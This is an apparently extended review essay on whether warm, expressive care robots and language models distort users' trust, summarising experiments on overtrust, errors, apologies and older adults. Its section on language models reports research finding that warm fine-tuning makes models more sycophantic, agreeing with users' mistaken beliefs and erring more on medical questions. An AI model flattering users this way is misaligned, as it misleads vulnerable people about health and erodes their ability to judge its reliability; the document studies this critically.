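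The flood scenario had no correct answer, so the experiment can measure persuasion but not overtrust. It does weaken the idea that warmth reliably increases deference, and it suggests that people already defer a lot to a plain, fluent assistant. Cheerful emojis may have seemed out of place in a discussion of flood risk. In contrast, Zhong and Ma's chatty assistant spoke aloud to older people about everyday health, which is closer to what a care robot does.

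### When a language model chooses the words

Zhong and Ma wrote both versions of their script, so they could make the assistant friendlier without changing its advice. A language model generates its tone and its advice through the same process. Developers usually make a model warmer by giving it written instructions that apply to every conversation (a system prompt) or by training it further on examples of warm replies (fine-tuning). Either method can change how often the model is right.

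Irfan and colleagues' robot used GPT-3.5 for conversation, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. In a related study, the robot's outdated and incorrect information confused older adults who talked to it individually. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but making them warmer could bring some back.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models, from the small Llama-8b to OpenAI's GPT-4o, to sound warmer. The training data was 1,617 real conversations in which GPT-4o had rewritten the replies in a warmer style, keeping the content the same. On factual questions, the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the test. Warm training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and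 4.9 on trivia.

The losses were larger in situations that a care robot is likely to meet. When the user mentioned being sad, the difference between the warm and original models grew from 7.4 points to 11.9. It was about 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Warm training made the models more sycophantic, meaning more likely to go along with a user's mistaken belief. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem.

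Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the larger models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, terse style. These models' error rates rose by as much as 3 points or fell by as much as 13. The researchers concluded that warmth, rather than the extra training, was the likely cause.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They fine-tuned three small models on a larger set of 15,870 conversations, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. The table shows the average loss of accuracy across the three models, calculated from their results.

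| Test | Loss after training on original replies | Loss after training on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 5 points | 5 points |
| Common misconceptions | 7 points | 6 points |
| Trivia | 7 points | 7 points |

On these tests, training on ordinary conversations hurt performance as much as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a mismatch between conversational training data and factual test questions. When they trained on a smaller set of examples that resembled the tests, most of the losses shrank, even when the replies were warm.

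The two teams' results conflict less than their titles suggest. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned only models of about eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and any extra training may harm models that small. That fits Ibrahim and colleagues' results, in which only the smallest model lost general knowledge. The cold-training control used larger models. Shi and colleagues' rebuttal is therefore a good reason to doubt that warmth itself causes the damage in small models, but it does not explain the results for larger ones. Small models may matter a lot for care robots, because Irfan and colleagues' participants wanted their conversations to stay private and a small model can run inside the robot.

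Shi and colleagues' experiments with system prompts also partly support Ibrahim and colleagues' findings. Instructing GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, without any fine-tuning, cut its trivia accuracy from 73% to 62%. The same instruction lowered the small Llama model's score on medical reasoning from 43% to 22%, but raised its mathematics score from 39% to 65%. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm prompts had weaker and less consistent effects than warm training. In both papers, indiscriminate warmth risks lowering accuracy, but the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the model and the task.

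A more selective instruction did better. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm about emotional matters and direct about factual ones, it got its best trivia score and lost only about one point in mathematics. But many questions in care are both emotional and factual, such as when someone in tears asks whether she can take a second sleeping tablet. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to medical questions, accuracy fell in five of the six model versions they tried. The unmodified Llama model sometimes directed the user to crisis support without answering the question. However, the same remarks improved all six versions' scores on a test of honesty under pressure.

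All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or 2025. Current models are considerably stronger, so the size of the losses may differ now.

### A gap that can widen from both sides

A friendlier script can change only one part of the calibration gap, the user's estimate of how often the robot is right. A warmer language model can also change how often it really is right:

change in gap = change in user's estimate − change in actual accuracy

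If accuracy falls, the second term is negative, and subtracting it makes the gap larger.

Suppose a plain-speaking robot answers 90% of health questions correctly and its users guess 88%, an underestimate of 2 points. A warm manner raises their guess to 92%. If the robot follows a script, its accuracy stays at 90%, so users now overestimate it by 2 points and are no further from the truth than before. If the warmth instead comes from fine-tuning that lowers accuracy by the 8.6 points Ibrahim and colleagues measured on medical questions, accuracy drops to 81.4% and users overestimate it by 10.6 points. The other numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a trust questionnaire could miss most of the problem, since users would rate both robots the same even though the second would make nearly twice as many mistakes.

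The harms from more errors and less checking multiply. If users of the plain robot check half its answers and catch 90% of the errors in those, 5.5 wrong answers in every 100 get through. If users of the warm robot check only a fifth and catch errors at the same rate, 15.3 get through, almost three times as many. This is a pessimistic case, because Yazan and colleagues did not find that warmth reduces checking. But even if users of the warm robot also checked half its answers, about 10 in 100 would get through, because it makes more errors.

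Sycophancy adds to the problem because its errors are hard for users to notice. If a man thinks he can double his dose after missing a tablet, and the robot agrees in a kind voice, he has less reason to check than if it had told him something he didn't expect. He may even come to think the robot is more accurate.

So far, the evidence for each side of the gap comes from separate experiments. Ibrahim and colleagues measured accuracy without asking users how accurate they thought the models were. *The Decision to Verify* fixed the chatbot's accuracy at 50% and observed the users. Neither experiment included a robot or a spoken voice. The gap would narrow again if users noticed the extra mistakes and lowered their estimates. They are more likely to notice a missed reminder than a plausible wrong answer about a tablet.

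## What people do when an expressive robot is wrong

Someone who catches a robot in a mistake can stop taking its advice, check it more often or carry on as before. This choice matters more for the person's safety than how they rate the robot on a questionnaire, and ratings don't reliably predict it. For more than a decade, researchers have studied how people respond to faulty robots, but only a handful of experiments have varied a robot's manner along with its reliability to test whether a smile or a kind voice makes a difference. Much of the evidence is therefore about faulty robots in general.

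### Following a robot that has already failed

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged a fire to find out whether people would follow an unreliable robot out of a building. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. The 42 volunteers, most of them college students, did not know what the study was about. A brightly coloured robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side led them to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher steered the robot and, for some volunteers, made it enter the wrong room and circle twice on the way. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away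 from the signposted doorway they had come in through.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had already seen it go wrong. In further trials, people began to question it only when it made obvious errors during the fire itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room with furniture in the way.

Following the robot to the back exit may have been reasonable, because smoke filled the route the volunteers knew, and a robot that is bad at finding a conference room can still know where the exits are. Following it toward the dark room is better evidence of overtrust. The researchers suspected that people had come to see the robot as an authority figure, much as the title "Doctor Li" raised trust in a loudspeaker's health advice. They did not vary the robot's manner, so the experiment cannot show whether more people would have followed a friendlier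 one.

Danger may also have made people more compliant. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, in *The Development of Overtrust*, point out that people did not follow a faulty robot in the Georgia Tech team's earlier virtual simulations, where nobody could come to harm. They suggest that in an emergency people may welcome the chance to share responsibility. If so, studies that use online videos could underestimate how readily people follow a robot in the same room.

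In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), a smoke alarm surprised 112 people in the middle of an experiment, and about 95% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), a robot and a crowd went different ways in a simulated emergency, and people were more likely to follow the robot when it explained itself. Explanations can make people more willing to accept bad instructions as well as good ones.

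In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Salem, Lakatos and colleagues had forty people, aged 19 to 60, come to a house near the University of Hertfordshire, supposedly to make lunch with a friend. The friend was out, and a home robot met them instead. The robot worked properly for some people and erratically for others, but both groups carried out its odd requests about as readily. Whether they could undo the result had more effect on whether they complied.

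That result is mildly reassuring for medicines, since nobody can take back a swallowed tablet. But the participants were guests in someone else's home and may have deferred to the household's robot out of politeness, a reason that wouldn't apply to people using their own reminder robot. Salem and colleagues also varied only the robot's performance, not its style.

People also respond to a robot's apparent purpose. Robohub's *In automation we trust* describes an experiment by Serena Booth, a student whose robot asked passers-by to let it into a student residence. People on their own let it in 19% of the time, but 76% of the time when it was delivering cookies. Only one of the 108 participants asked whether it had card access. Having a plausible job, as care robots do, raised compliance without any change of face or voice.

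### How checking fades

A care robot stays with people for months or years, much longer than a fire lasts. Ullrich and colleagues studied how overtrust develops over a longer period by asking 110 participants to imagine a four-week safari while a robot fed their cat at home. Each day they chose between going on safari, where they couldn't phone, and a dull drive to a village, where they could check on the cat and call for help. The robot worked perfectly until the fourth week, when it failed three days in a row. If participants had gone on safari on those days, the cat died.

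Trust rose quickly as good days accumulated, and people checked less. Personal experience outweighed demonstrations of the robot's skill and reports from other owners, which had little or only brief effect. The researchers did not vary expressiveness, so their result shows that people can stop checking even a robot with no charm. The participants also only imagined the cat, and going on safari was more fun than driving to a village, so some of the drop in checking may reflect boredom more than trust.

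A few good weeks are weaker evidence than they feel. In the invented example of the pill reminder, the robot named the wrong pill 2 times in 100. Over four weeks it announces 56 doses, and the chance that all of them are right is:

0.98^56 ≈ 0.32

About a third of the robot's users would see no errors in the first month. By the usual statistical standard, those users still couldn't rule out an error rate as high as 5%.

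Users who check less also see fewer of the robot's errors, so they have less reason to start checking more. The woman in that example who checked a fifth of her doses would catch only 18% of the errors, or 2 or 3 a year out of about 15. If she thought those were all the errors, she would put the error rate at about 1 in 280, when it is 1 in 50. If a robot's warm manner made her skip a few early checks, the effect could last, because she would lose the chance to find out that she was wrong. No experiment has tested this over months.

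### When the robot and the user remember differently

When a care robot gives wrong information, users often have only their own memory to check it against. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) tested whether people believe the robot or their memory. They showed 176 people, aged 41 on average, an online video of the robot Furhat working as a family healthcare assistant. In the video, a fictional user comes home from a mindfulness session. The robot says that it is 4 p.m. and time for the medication, but the user remembers that the right time is 5 p.m. Participants put themselves in the user's place and said what they would do.

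Of the 166 people who picked one of the two times, 113 (68%) chose the robot's time. This was one of the few experiments to vary the robot's manner. In half of the videos, the robot greeted the user, introduced itself, recalled earlier conversations, expressed empathy and gestured as it spoke. In the other half, it gave only the necessary information.

The sociable robot persuaded 62 of 84 people (74%) and the plain one 51 of 82 (62%). This difference could be due to chance, as Wang and colleagues report, but the experiment was too small to show that manner makes no difference. The true effect could lie anywhere from a reduction of about 3 percentage points to an increase of about 26. Ratings of reliability and competence did not differ significantly between the versions.

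If the 12-point difference is real, it may not be a halo effect. The sociable robot recalled past conversations, which is a reason to think it keeps good records, and the dispute was about a record. A cleaner test would give both robots the same memory and vary only the greeting, empathy and gestures.

Wang and colleagues describe their participants as prone to overtrust, but the video never makes clear whether the robot or the user was right. People forget medication times, and a machine with a stored schedule may be the better guide. Of the 63 people who thought the user had most likely made a mistake, 55 followed the robot, which is consistent with that belief. It is more worrying that 16 of the 35 people who thought the robot was probably at fault, for instance through a malfunction or wrong information, would still have taken the medicine at 4 p.m. Twelve of another 35, who suspected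 that somebody else had changed the settings, would have done the same. An hour's difference may have seemed harmless to them, and nothing in the scenario indicated that it wasn't.

The researchers also varied how much the robot explained. When it showed its records, 22% of participants blamed the user's memory, compared with 50% when it simply repeated itself. Many more of those shown the records suspected that a partner or child had changed the settings. Yet participants' decisions about what they would swallow did not change significantly.

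### Preferring the robot that drops the eggs

*Believing in BERT* (Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues, 2016) came closer to testing charm against reliability. At the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, BERT2, a humanoid robot with a digital face, handed polystyrene eggs to 21 people aged 22 to 72 as they made a pretend omelette. They worked with three versions of the robot, as if interviewing each for a job as a kitchen assistant. Version A was silent and dropped nothing. Version B was also silent, but dropped an egg and tried again with a different movement. Version C asked whether they were ready for each egg, dropped one, looked sad, apologised and said it would try something different.

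| Version | Manner | Dropped an egg | Trust (1 to 5) | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | People who would hire it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Silent | No | 2.57 | 2.23 | 6 |
| B | Silent | Yes | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| C | Spoke, showed regret | Yes | 2.66 | 2.76 | 15 |

Dropping an egg lowered people's trust in the silent robot by about half a point. They trusted the expressive robot, which also dropped an egg, as much as a robot that made no mistake. Most people also preferred the expressive robot, even though the job took about 50% longer and its speech recognition failed in at least nine of the 21 sessions. In one session, a man had to say "yes" four times before the robot let go of the egg.

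Participants also said that the task with version C felt shorter, although it took about two minutes longer, and three thought the faultless version A was slow by comparison. Speed can be measured with a watch, so this is rare direct evidence that a robot's manner can distort people's estimates of its performance.

People's choice to hire version C is still weak evidence of overtrust. Version C differed from B in several ways, and people had good reason to value some of them. It told people when to hold out their hands, which the silent versions left them to guess, and one participant said that this removed the nervousness. The researchers also didn't test a version that was both expressive and faultless, so nobody knows how much trust the expressive robot lost by dropping the egg. The choice carried no risk, and two people who hired version C said that they would reconsider for a task at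 work.

The most important finding for care may be that a participant lied to the robot. After the omelette, version C asked whether it had done well and whether it had got the job. One woman said "yes", then chose version A on the questionnaire. Another participant wrote "emotional blackmail" on his notepad. One man felt bad refusing because he thought the robot's face had looked sad, although it had not changed at that point.

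Hamacher and colleagues wonder what would happen if people lied to spare the feelings of a robot that asks older people whether they have taken their medicine. A user who falsely says "yes" puts a false entry in the record, which a daughter or nurse may rely on. The user would then have made the robot less reliable for everyone else, despite having judged it correctly.

Mistakes can make a robot more appealing. In an experiment described in World Economic Forum's *We find faulty robots more likeable. This is why* (2017), people noticed a robot's errors but liked it better than one that worked perfectly, and did not rate it significantly less intelligent. But an awkward handover or a social blunder is easy to forgive. In Masala and Giorgi's example, social behaviour did not make up for the medication error, which suggests that a robot's charm makes up for less as the stakes rise.

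### What an error does to trust

The fullest account of how trust falls after an error is *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2026). According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a robot that a hidden operator controlled from a script. For half of them, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh" while listening. For the others, it followed the same script but stayed still.

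Each man went through three rounds, which began with four minutes of small talk about subjects such as travel or music. He then imagined being stranded on a desert island and chose the most useful of three objects, and Pepper argued for a different one. Finally, he ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's opinion and could change his ranking. Pepper made sense in the first two rounds, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, asked him to repeat himself and gave illogical reasons for its choices.

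The researchers measured trust with questionnaires and influence by how often the men changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion. Humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* reports that the influence score fell 60%, from 0.25 to 0.10. Reported trust also fell sharply, whether or not Pepper used gestures and eye contact.

These results differ from those of the evacuation and home experiments, in which a robot's earlier failures hardly changed what people did. One likely reason is that a man choosing a painting can fall back on his own opinion, while a visitor in a smoke-filled corridor may have no better guide than the robot. Many care decisions are like the second case, because a person who can't remember the dose has little to check the robot's answer against.

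The drop in influence may also have little to do with trust. Pepper's arguments in the third round were illogical, so a man who weighed each argument on its merits would have changed his mind less often even if he trusted the robot as much as before. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would need to have Pepper give good arguments again and see whether its influence returned.

Accounts of the study disagree about whether expressiveness made the loss of trust worse. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* says that trust in the expressive robot "declined faster and more dramatically", while Drexel University says that trust dropped for both versions "alike". Four of the researchers agree with Drexel. In *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) write that errors damaged trust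 and influence whether or not the robot was expressive, but that expressiveness changed how participants' brains handled the errors. The article's title therefore overstates the result they describe.

Expressiveness could also have raised trust before anything went wrong, as the halo effect predicts. According to the study's abstract, expressive design increases engagement, and Drexel University describes a more immediate bond. But neither reports that people trusted the animated Pepper more, or were more influenced by it, by the end of the two good rounds. People can enjoy talking with a lively robot without thinking it knows more.

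The two versions of Pepper differed mainly in how they affected the men's brain activity and hormones, and in how trust related to behaviour. A forehead sensor tracked two regions of the prefrontal cortex, one that monitors uncertainty and broken rules and another that helps people work out what others intend. When the animated Pepper misbehaved, both regions became more active and more closely synchronised. Closer synchrony predicted more oxytocin in the men's saliva, more oxytocin predicted less trust, and men who trusted the robot less were less influenced by it. The researchers did not find this chain with the motionless Pepper, and trust did not predict what the men did there. They conclude that people treat a lively robot's mistake as a social offence and a still robot's as a glitch.

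This chain comes from exploratory analyses, which look for patterns the researchers did not set out to test, so some of the links may be chance. The groups were also small. With 25 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link could easily be significant in one group but not in the other. The failing round always came last, when the men had been talking to a robot for a long time. Topoglu and colleagues ran further analyses that balanced the order and found only slight support in the same direction.

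The rise in oxytocin, popularly called the "love hormone", is less strange than it sounds. Ayaz and colleagues interpret it as a sign of suspicion, but ordinary stress could also explain it, since being interrupted by an illogical partner is unpleasant. *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels* notes that several studies have linked stress to higher oxytocin and that even an unfamiliar laboratory can raise it. In its experiment, levels fell in the people who spent time with PARO, and those with the lowest levels were the most willing to meet it again.

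All the participants in Topoglu and colleagues' experiment were young men, and every error the robot made was a breach of manners or logic. A robot that politely announces the wrong tablet breaks no social rule, so it may never provoke the reaction they recorded. We learn a good deal from the experiment about how people punish a rude robot, but very little about how they respond to a courteous one that is wrong.

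Robots controlled by hidden operators make errors on schedule, which autonomous robots don't. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) let a small robot called Misty run without human help while people solved a detective puzzle with it. One version offered encouragement when people seemed frustrated, and the other mostly answered questions. People trusted the encouraging version more, although they solved the puzzle no more accurately with it. As Misty's understanding of speech broke down, that advantage shrank, and people's feelings about the robot suffered more than their judgements of its reliability. The pilot study was small and attrition disturbed the random assignment, but it suggests that warmth raises trust much less when the conversation breaks down.

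*A matter of consequences* found that errors damaged trust more when they came early or had severe consequences. In that study, 154 people followed an interactive storyboard and another six met a real robot repeatedly over three weeks. In a four-day experiment from Topoglu's doctoral dissertation, *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions* (2026), people worked with both a faulty and a good robot, and those who met the faulty one first later reported more rapport with the good one. Early mistakes reduce trust in a robot, but they also warn its owner to keep checking. The owner of a charming care robot that makes no mistakes in its first month, when habits form, gets no such warning.

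### What an apology restores

Designers can program a robot to win back trust after an error by apologising, explaining or promising to do better. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) measured how much a sad face and an apology restore trust. Thirty people worked with a four-legged robot on two construction tasks. The robot fetched bricks for a small wall in one task and counted the bricks left in a storage area in the other. After a success, it looked glad and briefly confirmed the result. After a failure, it looked sad, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants rated their trust repeatedly on a 14-item questionnaire.

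Trust rose when the robot succeeded and dropped sharply when it failed. An apology then restored 44% of the loss in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. For example, if a rating fell from 75 to 50, a 44% recovery would bring it to 61.

After the robot apologized, ratings of its communication and interaction recovered most. Ratings of its competence recovered only partly, and ratings of its autonomy changed least. The apology therefore did more for social trust than for competence trust. This is roughly how a careful user should respond, because an apology shows good manners but doesn't indicate whether the next brick count will be right.

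Naderi and colleagues' design has no robot that fails and says nothing, so some of the recovery may have happened anyway as the shock wore off. Hamacher and colleagues did include a silent failure, and their apologetic robot scored 0.66 points higher for trust on the five-point scale, but that robot also talked throughout the task. Together, the two experiments make it likely that apologies help, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from the apology. Naderi and colleagues also found that participants in their mid-twenties showed the most lasting recovery and older ones the most cautious changes, but with 30 people the age groups were very small.

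Whether a robot should try to repair trust after an error depends on how far the user's trust fell. Suppose a robot gets 49 of 50 doses right, and its user puts its accuracy at 98%. One more error makes the record 49 out of 51, or about 96%. If she now believes the robot is right only 70% of the time, she has overreacted, and an apology that brings her estimate back towards 96% improves her calibration. If the apology brings it back to 98%, she is ignoring the error. A designer can't know which effect an apology will have without measuring the user's estimate, because the apology is equally soothing in both cases.

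An apology can be informative when the robot also changes what it does. Version C of the kitchen robot said that it would try something different, and then did. Some participants believed it had noticed its mistake and were impressed, but the researchers had programmed the drop, the sad face and the apology together. A care robot that can detect its own errors deserves some extra trust, but only for the kinds of error it can detect. Its user may come to expect an apology whenever something goes wrong, and take silence as a sign that the answer was right. But the robot will also stay silent if it names the wrong tablet and doesn't detect the error. Ayaz and colleagues plan to test apologies with Pepper next, and a useful version of that experiment would include some errors for which the robot never apologises.

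## Older adults

Older people are the main users of care robots, but most of the experiments described so far tested students or working-age adults. The results may not apply to older people, because older people may notice a machine's mistakes less often and usually have less experience with robots.

### Whether older people trust machines more

In laboratory tasks, older adults tend to rely too much on imperfect machines. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* gives the usual explanation, which is that working memory, the ability to hold several pieces of information in mind at once, weakens with age. People with less working memory may miss an error, fail to connect it with earlier ones, or struggle to think of what else to do once they notice it.

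In opinion surveys, however, older adults are more negative than younger ones about self-driving cars. The pattern seems different for care robots. *Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults* (Tavares de Carvalho, Raimundo and Piçarra, 2026) describes an online survey of 235 adults, mostly from the Lisbon area, in which the youngest generation reported the most fear and discomfort, while older people were more pragmatic. *Mapping ethical issues in the use of smart home health technologies*, a systematic review, includes studies in which older people trusted devices less than human carers, and others in which they thought devices safer and more reliable than people. In *Anthropomorphic Interfaces on Automation Trust, Dependence, and Performance*, the psychologist Pak notes that researchers have found both overtrust and undertrust in older users.

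Surveys and laboratory tasks can give different results and both be right, because most survey respondents have never used the machine they are asked about, while laboratory participants are responding to one that has just given them an answer. A woman could dislike the idea of a care robot and still defer to one when she uses it.

### A doctor's picture on a diabetes app

*Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance* (Pak, Fink and colleagues, 2012) tested both trust and behaviour in 45 people aged 18 to 26 and 45 people aged 64 to 83. None of them had diabetes, but they were asked to imagine that they had just learned they did, and to answer 30 questions about managing it. Some answered alone, and the others received suggestions from a smartphone app that showed either a picture of gears or a photograph of a smiling doctor.

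The app was right on 20 of the 30 questions with either picture, and it made its first mistake on the eighth question, after people had had time to start trusting it. They could accept its suggestion, reject it, or first "peek" at the other possible answers, which represented asking a friend or a doctor. The researchers could therefore measure whether people checked the app's suggestions, in addition to using a questionnaire.

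The doctor's picture in Pak and colleagues' study influenced how much both younger and older adults depended on the app, but it mainly raised younger adults' trust ratings. The researchers had expected it to affect older adults more. A questionnaire alone would have suggested that the picture had little effect on older people. The doctor's title in Zhong and Ma's experiment did raise older people's ratings, but their "Doctor Li" also spoke and introduced herself.

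Relying more on this app could help or hurt users. Someone who accepted every suggestion would get 20 answers right, which is an improvement for a person who could get only 15 alone but a loss for one who could get 25. Pak and colleagues recommend human-like features where people underuse a fairly reliable aid. This is sensible if the designer knows that people underuse it, but the same picture would do harm on an app that people already follow too readily.

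### Smiling at people over 65

*The Influence of Robot Facial Expression and Inclusion Behavior on Rapport* (2026) tested how older adults respond to a robot's smile. In Taiwan, 53 people aged 65 to 85, mostly women, played a game with two Kebbi robots for about 12 minutes. Players took turns performing an action, such as flapping their arms like wings, and naming who should go next. One robot named the human player on about 75% of its turns and the other on about 25%. One robot smiled and the other scowled. Afterwards, participants rated their trust in each robot on a six-point scale.

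| Group | Robot that usually chose the player | Robot that usually ignored the player |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (27 people) | Smiling: 4.48 | Scowling: 4.66 |
| Group 2 (26 people) | Scowling: 4.55 | Smiling: 5.13 |

Smiling robots received an average trust rating of 4.79, and scowling ones 4.61. Dislike of the scowl, which had furrowed brows and a wrinkled nose, could explain the whole 0.18 difference, as dislike of a downturned mouth did in Song and Luximon's picture experiment. The researchers showed a neutral face only in the practice round and did not report trust ratings for it.

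The highest score, 5.13, went to a smiling robot that mostly ignored the player. The researchers concluded that a smile matters most when a robot's behaviour is unfriendly, because people then look to its face for clues about its intentions. But each person met only two of the four kinds of robot, so this conclusion depends on comparing people in different groups. If people in group 2 simply gave every robot 0.27 points more than people in group 1 did, correcting for that would leave 4.28 for their scowling robot and 4.86 for their smiling one. The smile would then add 0.20 points whether or not the robot ignored the player, and would no longer matter more when the robot was unfriendly.

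There is some reason to suspect such a difference. Group 2 was more accepting of robots before the game started, averaging 36.1 out of 40 against 34.0 in group 1. The researchers report that no starting difference between the groups came close to statistical significance, but the averages and spreads they give for this one imply a p-value of about 0.05, which is borderline.

The table shows a more consistent pattern unrelated to faces. In both groups, people gave higher trust ratings to the robot that ignored them. The difference averaged about 0.38 points across all participants, twice the difference for smiling. The researchers report the smaller difference as significant and the larger one as not. That is hard to reconcile with their averages, so at least one of the printed results is probably wrong.

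It is unclear why participants would trust the inattentive robot more. They chose it more often than the attentive one, and several explained that they wanted everyone to have a fair turn. University students in an earlier study by the same team had preferred to choose the attentive robot. But neither robot could be right or wrong about anything in the game, so participants could not judge how reliable the robots were. Their trust ratings probably reflect how much they enjoyed each robot's company.

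Hille, Bürvenich and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Android Robots Displaying Emotion on Humans*, had eight people over 60 and four professionals talk for about half an hour with a robot built to look like a young woman. A hidden researcher wrote the robot's lines and triggered its expressions. The robot could smile and show sadness, anger and surprise, but most people remembered only the smile. One participant found its nods reassuring, and one of the professionals said that the smile made her feel understood and encouraged her to talk more.

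Hille and colleagues reported interviews rather than trust scores, so their study cannot show that the smile made anyone believe the android more. It does suggest that a smile could matter indirectly, by getting users to talk more. A user who talks more will ask more questions, and if she asks about her health, she will receive more answers that could be wrong. One participant worried about people spending all their time with a partner that never disagreed with them, a danger that sycophantic language models also pose.

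### A warm robot and the wrong supplement

Masala and Giorgi cite a medication experiment as evidence that warmth cannot make up for mistakes. It was a small pilot study at the University of Plymouth, reported in *Friendly but Faulty* (Giorgi, Tirotto and colleagues, 2022). Seventeen people sat opposite a NAO robot, which told them to take either a blue daytime supplement or a red night-time one, though nobody swallowed any. The participants' average age was 73, but about two were between 40 and 60.

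The warm robot offered a handshake, commented on the person's mood and promised to always be there with reminders. The cold one was polite but impersonal. For ten of the participants, the robot named the red pill instead of the blue one, then corrected itself. The warm robot apologised with a hand on its chest and a slight bow, and the cold one apologised briefly. Participants then rated six statements about their trust on a five-point scale.

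| Robot | Error | People | Average trust | Median trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | No | 3 | 4.11 | 3.83 |
| Cold | No | 4 | 3.33 | 3.75 |
| Warm | Yes | 4 | 3.12 | 3.08 |
| Cold | Yes | 6 | 3.11 | 3.33 |

Judging by the averages, warmth seems to raise trust by almost 0.8 points as long as the robot makes no mistakes, and a single error seems to remove that gain. If that were right, it would be worrying, because users who happened to see no errors in their first month would trust the robot more and have no reason to question that trust.

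But the medians (middle scores) are almost the same for the warm and cold robots that made no error. The difference between the averages comes mostly from one participant. The only three scores that fit the published average, median and spread for the warm robot are 3.5, 3.83 and 5, so one person gave it full marks on every statement. If that person had given 3.83 instead, the average would have been 3.72. Giorgi and colleagues describe the pattern without testing it for statistical significance, which is appropriate for groups of three to six people. In a later review, Masala and Giorgi write that the error "significantly reduced" trust, which is a stronger claim than the pilot can support.

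The error was also unusually easy to notice. The researchers had told participants beforehand which pill was which, had labelled the cups, and had the robot correct itself almost at once. A small loss of trust in a robot that corrects its own mistake may be appropriate. The experiment did not test how older people respond when a kind robot names the wrong pill and does not correct itself, which could hurt them.

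Not all participants welcomed the warmth. The robot offered its hand to seven people, but only three shook it, and one of those complained of "very hard cold fingers". Another person avoided the handshake because of Covid. But an 80-year-old who met the cold robot called it efficient but said that older people need empathy and solidarity, which it could not show.

### Mistakes that people don't mention

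In *Do Mistakes Matter?*, Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson (2024) studied robots that touch or feed people, whose mistakes are hard to miss. Ten younger adults (median age 26) took part at Carnegie Mellon University, and nine older adults (median age 83) at an independent living facility near Pittsburgh. A feeding robot called Obi scooped food and raised the spoon towards the person's mouth. It worked properly three times, then made three planned errors in the next six attempts. When it made an error, it might come up with an empty spoon, tilt the spoon out of reach, spill food on the person, or catch the spoon on the bowl and fling food at them.

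The older adults' trust in the feeding robot did not change significantly at any point, while the younger adults' trust in it fell after the errors started and stayed low. The younger adults also had a second robot wipe shaving cream off their legs. Their trust in that robot fell and then recovered, although it kept making mistakes. The older adults did only the feeding task because the researchers couldn't move the hospital bed and overhead camera to the facility.

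When Wald and colleagues directly compared the size of the change in trust between the two groups, the difference was not significant, so the results do not show that older adults forgive robots more easily. A fall in trust can be detectable among ten people and undetectable among nine even if the two groups do not really differ. The results are, however, evidence against the researchers' prediction that errors would damage older adults' trust more.

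In interviews about whether the feeding robot had done what they expected, eight of nine younger adults mentioned its errors, but only four of nine older adults did. When discussing buying or using the robot, older adults talked mostly about matters other than its performance, such as its cost or whether a person would do the job more kindly. These made up 83% of their comments, compared with 52% of the younger adults'.

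If older people notice fewer errors, their estimate of the robot's reliability will stay high while its performance drops, and the calibration gap will grow even if the robot isn't expressive. Yet the five who mentioned no errors may have noticed them and been too polite to complain to visiting researchers, or may not have known what a feeding robot is supposed to do. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with imaginary self-driving cars that fits the idea that older people notice fewer errors. Younger adults lowered their trust more than older adults did when a car was unreliable. Wald and colleagues did not vary how expressive their robots were, so nobody knows whether a friendly face would make the errors even easier to overlook.

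### From a word game to medicines

People also have to decide whether they can rely on a robot that does one job well to do another. In *Older Adults' Perceptions of Robots with Differing Intelligence in Social Multi-Robot Interactions* (Giorgi, Rajapakse and colleagues, 2025), 23 people aged 60 to 80 played a word game with two robots at once. They were Buddy, a small wheeled robot with a face on a screen, and NAO. Players had to think of a city, an animal and an object beginning with a given letter. One robot always answered correctly, and the other made mistakes such as "Pucharest", which its partner corrected. The robots swapped roles for half of the participants so that their looks could not explain the results.

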